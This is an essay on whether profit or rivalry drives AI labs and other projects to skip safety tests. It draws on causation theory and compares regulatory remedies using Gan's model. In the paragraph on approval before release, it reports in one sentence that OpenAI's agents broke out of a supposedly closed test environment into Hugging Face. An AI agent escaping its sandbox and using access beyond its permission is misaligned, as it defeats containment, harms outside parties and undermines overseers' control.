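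For the skipped tests, one such list contains the money, a close rival, an executive with the power to order the cut, and the absence of any rule against it. Together these were enough for the tests to be skipped. Without the money, the rest of the list is not enough, because glory is not on it, so the money was a cause. A second list with glory in place of the money shows that glory was a cause too. The rival is on both lists, and without it neither the executive nor the scientist would have had a reason to skip the tests. In this example, the rival therefore also passes the ordinary counterfactual test, while the two motives pass only Wright's.

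The test also works when no motive is sufficient alone. Suppose three directors all vote to skip safety tests, and two votes are enough. One wants income, another wants prestige and the third fears a reckless competitor. No single vote is necessary or sufficient, but each forms a majority with either of the others, so each is a cause.

By contrast, a motive that was only a backup is not a cause, just as a second fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause of the damage. Suppose the executive had already cancelled the tests for money, and the scientist would have objected to them only if they had gone ahead. Her wish for glory was then not a cause. The money was the cause, even though removing it would not have saved the tests. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that philosophers writing about causation have been using the two different concepts in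 its title. In those terms, the money contributed to the cancellation but made no difference to whether it happened. Hitchcock (2003) goes further in *Of Humean Bondage* and doubts that any single relation can be called "the" causal relation.

A historian who wants to know why the lab skipped the tests should ask whether profit-seeking contributed to that decision. A legislator who is thinking of capping profits needs to know whether a cap would change what labs do. It may not if the desire for glory would lead them to take the same risks.

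Investigators can often find out when each fire reached a house, but motives leave less evidence. Wright and Puppe admit that it is often hard to prove that one reason among many caused a decision. Joseph Rotblat's conversations at Los Alamos are some of the best evidence in any of the cases, because he asked his colleagues why they were staying after the German threat had gone. But their answers do not show whether curiosity about the bomb had been driving them all along or became important only once they needed another reason to continue.

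### Profit and rivalry over time

Profit and rivalry can also strengthen each other, so which one we blame may depend on where we start the story. If we start in 2019, with OpenAI accepting investors and later rushing its tests, we may blame profit. If we start in 2015, with OpenAI's founders trying to keep up with Google, which eventually led them to seek investors, we may blame rivalry. If we start in 2014, with Google using its advertising wealth to buy DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and alarming the people who would found OpenAI, we may blame profit again.

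Profit-seeking and racing can each cause the other at different times without the explanation being circular. OpenAI's rivalry with Google in 2015 can help explain why it took investors' money in 2019. That money can help explain ChatGPT, which can help explain Google's hurry in 2023. Each of these claims is either true or false, and none contradicts the others. Whether profit caused the race or the race caused the need for profit has no general answer, but it does have an answer for a particular decision.

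The effect of removing a cause also depends on when we remove it. If OpenAI had refused all investors in 2019, it might have lacked the computers to stay in the race. If its shareholders disappeared tomorrow, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with it, partly because of what OpenAI did with the shareholders' money.

The longer the period, the harder it is to change either profit-seeking or racing without also changing the other. A cap on profits would not change how many labs are competing next month, but over ten years it might discourage investors from funding new ones. A study of a single product launch could therefore correctly find that the cap had no effect on rivalry, even if the cap reduced rivalry over the whole decade.

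### Questions that have an answer

"Why?" usually means "why this and not that?", as a well-known story about the bank robber Willie Sutton shows. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post on explanation, points out that the story is apocryphal. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that that's where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton gives a good explanation of why he robs banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

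Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causation itself involves contrasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains that, in his theory, a full causal claim has the form "one thing *rather than another* caused one result *rather than another*." Other philosophers think that only our questions about causes involve contrasts, not causation itself. The contrasts are useful here whichever view is right.

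We can't say whether a lab would have tested for longer without the profit motive until we specify what would have motivated it instead. If a desire for prestige replaced the desire for profit, the lab might hurry just as much. If it had a fixed budget and no particular wish to win, it might not hurry at all. According to *Causation and contrast classes*, causation is well defined only if either all of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternative results or none are, and here some may be while others are not.

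Several more precise questions do have answers, at least in principle.

Any explanation of why someone races instead of working at their own pace has to mention a prize, and the prize differs from case to case. Google was defending its search income, OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from controlling AI, and the biologists wanted credit for their discoveries.

To explain why a company cut testing when it did, we need to identify something that changed. For Google, that was the arrival of a rival. Its search income is a good explanation for why it declared an emergency instead of ignoring a small company's chatbot. The rival and the income explain different things, so there is no need to assign each a percentage of the blame.

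An explanation of why one organisation took a risk and another didn't must point to something that differed between them. The makers of the Russian vaccine and the nine companies differed in whether they could get the reward they were seeking without phase 3 evidence.

This last kind of comparison can miss a cause that affects every organisation equally, as one lab's desire for profit can in Polborn's model.

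Organisations tend to keep the precautions that help them get what they want, as DuPont did with B Reactor's spare fuel channels and Google did with its stricter standards for search. DuPont had the same rival and the same one-dollar fee when it added the channels and when it settled for temporary waste tanks, so neither can explain why it was more careful with the reactor than with the waste. The cases are more consistent about which precautions organisations drop than about whether profit or rivalry is worse.

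People who say that profit matters more than racing may have any of these questions in mind. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines what it can mean to call one cause more important than another, to find out whether courts could use such comparisons to divide responsibility for harm. Two people who disagree about AI companies could first check that they are making the same comparison.

### What each remedy would change

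Even a correct division of the blame between profit and racing would be a poor guide to what to do. Lewontin warned against a similar mistake in genetics, assuming that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. Poor eyesight can run in families, but glasses correct it. If the pressure to take risks is the prize multiplied by the rivalry, halving either one halves the pressure regardless of which is more to blame, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easier to reduce.

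Gan's model gives some idea of how different remedies compare, although the numbers are illustrative. From a starting risk of 75%:

- Cutting the winner's prize by two-thirds lowers the risk to 49%.
- Making the contest half as sensitive to speed also lowers it to 49%.
- Having two labs instead of three lowers it to 53%.
- A common rule that delays every lab by no more than 12 months lowers it to 47%.

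These remedies have nearly the same effect in the model, so the choice between them would depend on their costs and whether anyone could enforce them. In practice, however, the available remedies change different things.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Capping or sharing profit** | How much money the winner gets | Rivals and non-monetary prizes |
| **Fewer rivals** | How many labs compete | The profit motive and harm to outsiders |
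| **Agreements** | How much a lab gains by hurrying | The profit motive, and labs that do not sign |
| **Liability** | Who pays for harm | Rivals, and harm too large for a company to pay for |
| **Approval before release** | Whether a careless lab can collect the prize | Rivals, and dangers that arise before release |
| **Public ownership** | Who gets the profit, and perhaps what the lab is for | Foreign rivals and non-monetary prizes |

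**Capping or sharing profit** works only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose a lab will be worth $4 billion if it wins and $1 billion if it loses. A 50% tax on everything would reduce these amounts to $2 billion and $0.5 billion. Winning would still be worth four times as much as losing, so in Gan's model the lab would go exactly as fast as before. A tax on the winner's extra $3 billion would slow it down, and so would a promise to share that money with the losers. (A general tax could still help if the owners fear a catastrophe for reasons other than money, because the fear would stay the same while the prize shrank.)

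**Having fewer rivals** is a riskier remedy, because the models disagree about whether it would help, and even a monopolist may harm outsiders.

Agreements can remove the advantage of moving fast without removing the rivals or the profit. If Gan's common rule could delay the labs for as long as they jointly wanted, the risk would be 6% instead of 47%, but the delay would last more than four years. Rival companies and governments might trust each other for one year, but four or more would be much harder.

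**Liability** makes a lab pay for harm it would otherwise leave to others. The closest equivalent in Gan's model is making each lab count all the danger it adds to the industry, which lowers the risk to 33% even though the labs still compete. Real liability is limited because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Governments also often remove or limit liability for work they badly want done. The American government protected DuPont from liability at Hanford, did the same for the makers of Covid-19 vaccines, and limits what nuclear companies must pay after a catastrophe. An AI company that persuaded the government it was in a race with China might get similar protection.

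**Approval before release** has the best support from the cases, since the vaccine companies waited for evidence even though they were racing for large profits. It depends on a regulator that can resist pressure to hurry. Russia's health ministry registered a vaccine after tests on 76 people, and the White House held up the FDA's guidance for weeks. AI can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from what was supposed to be a closed test environment, so a release rule would not have stopped them. Regulators would also have to approve some kinds of training and internal use.

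Public ownership changes little unless it also changes the organisation's goals. The Manhattan Project, the Gamaleya Institute and the structural genomics groups all depended on public money. The bomb project's leaders wanted to beat Germany, and Russia's leaders wanted the first registered vaccine, so both projects took large risks to save time. The genomics groups had less reason to be first, and they took longer over the important proteins.
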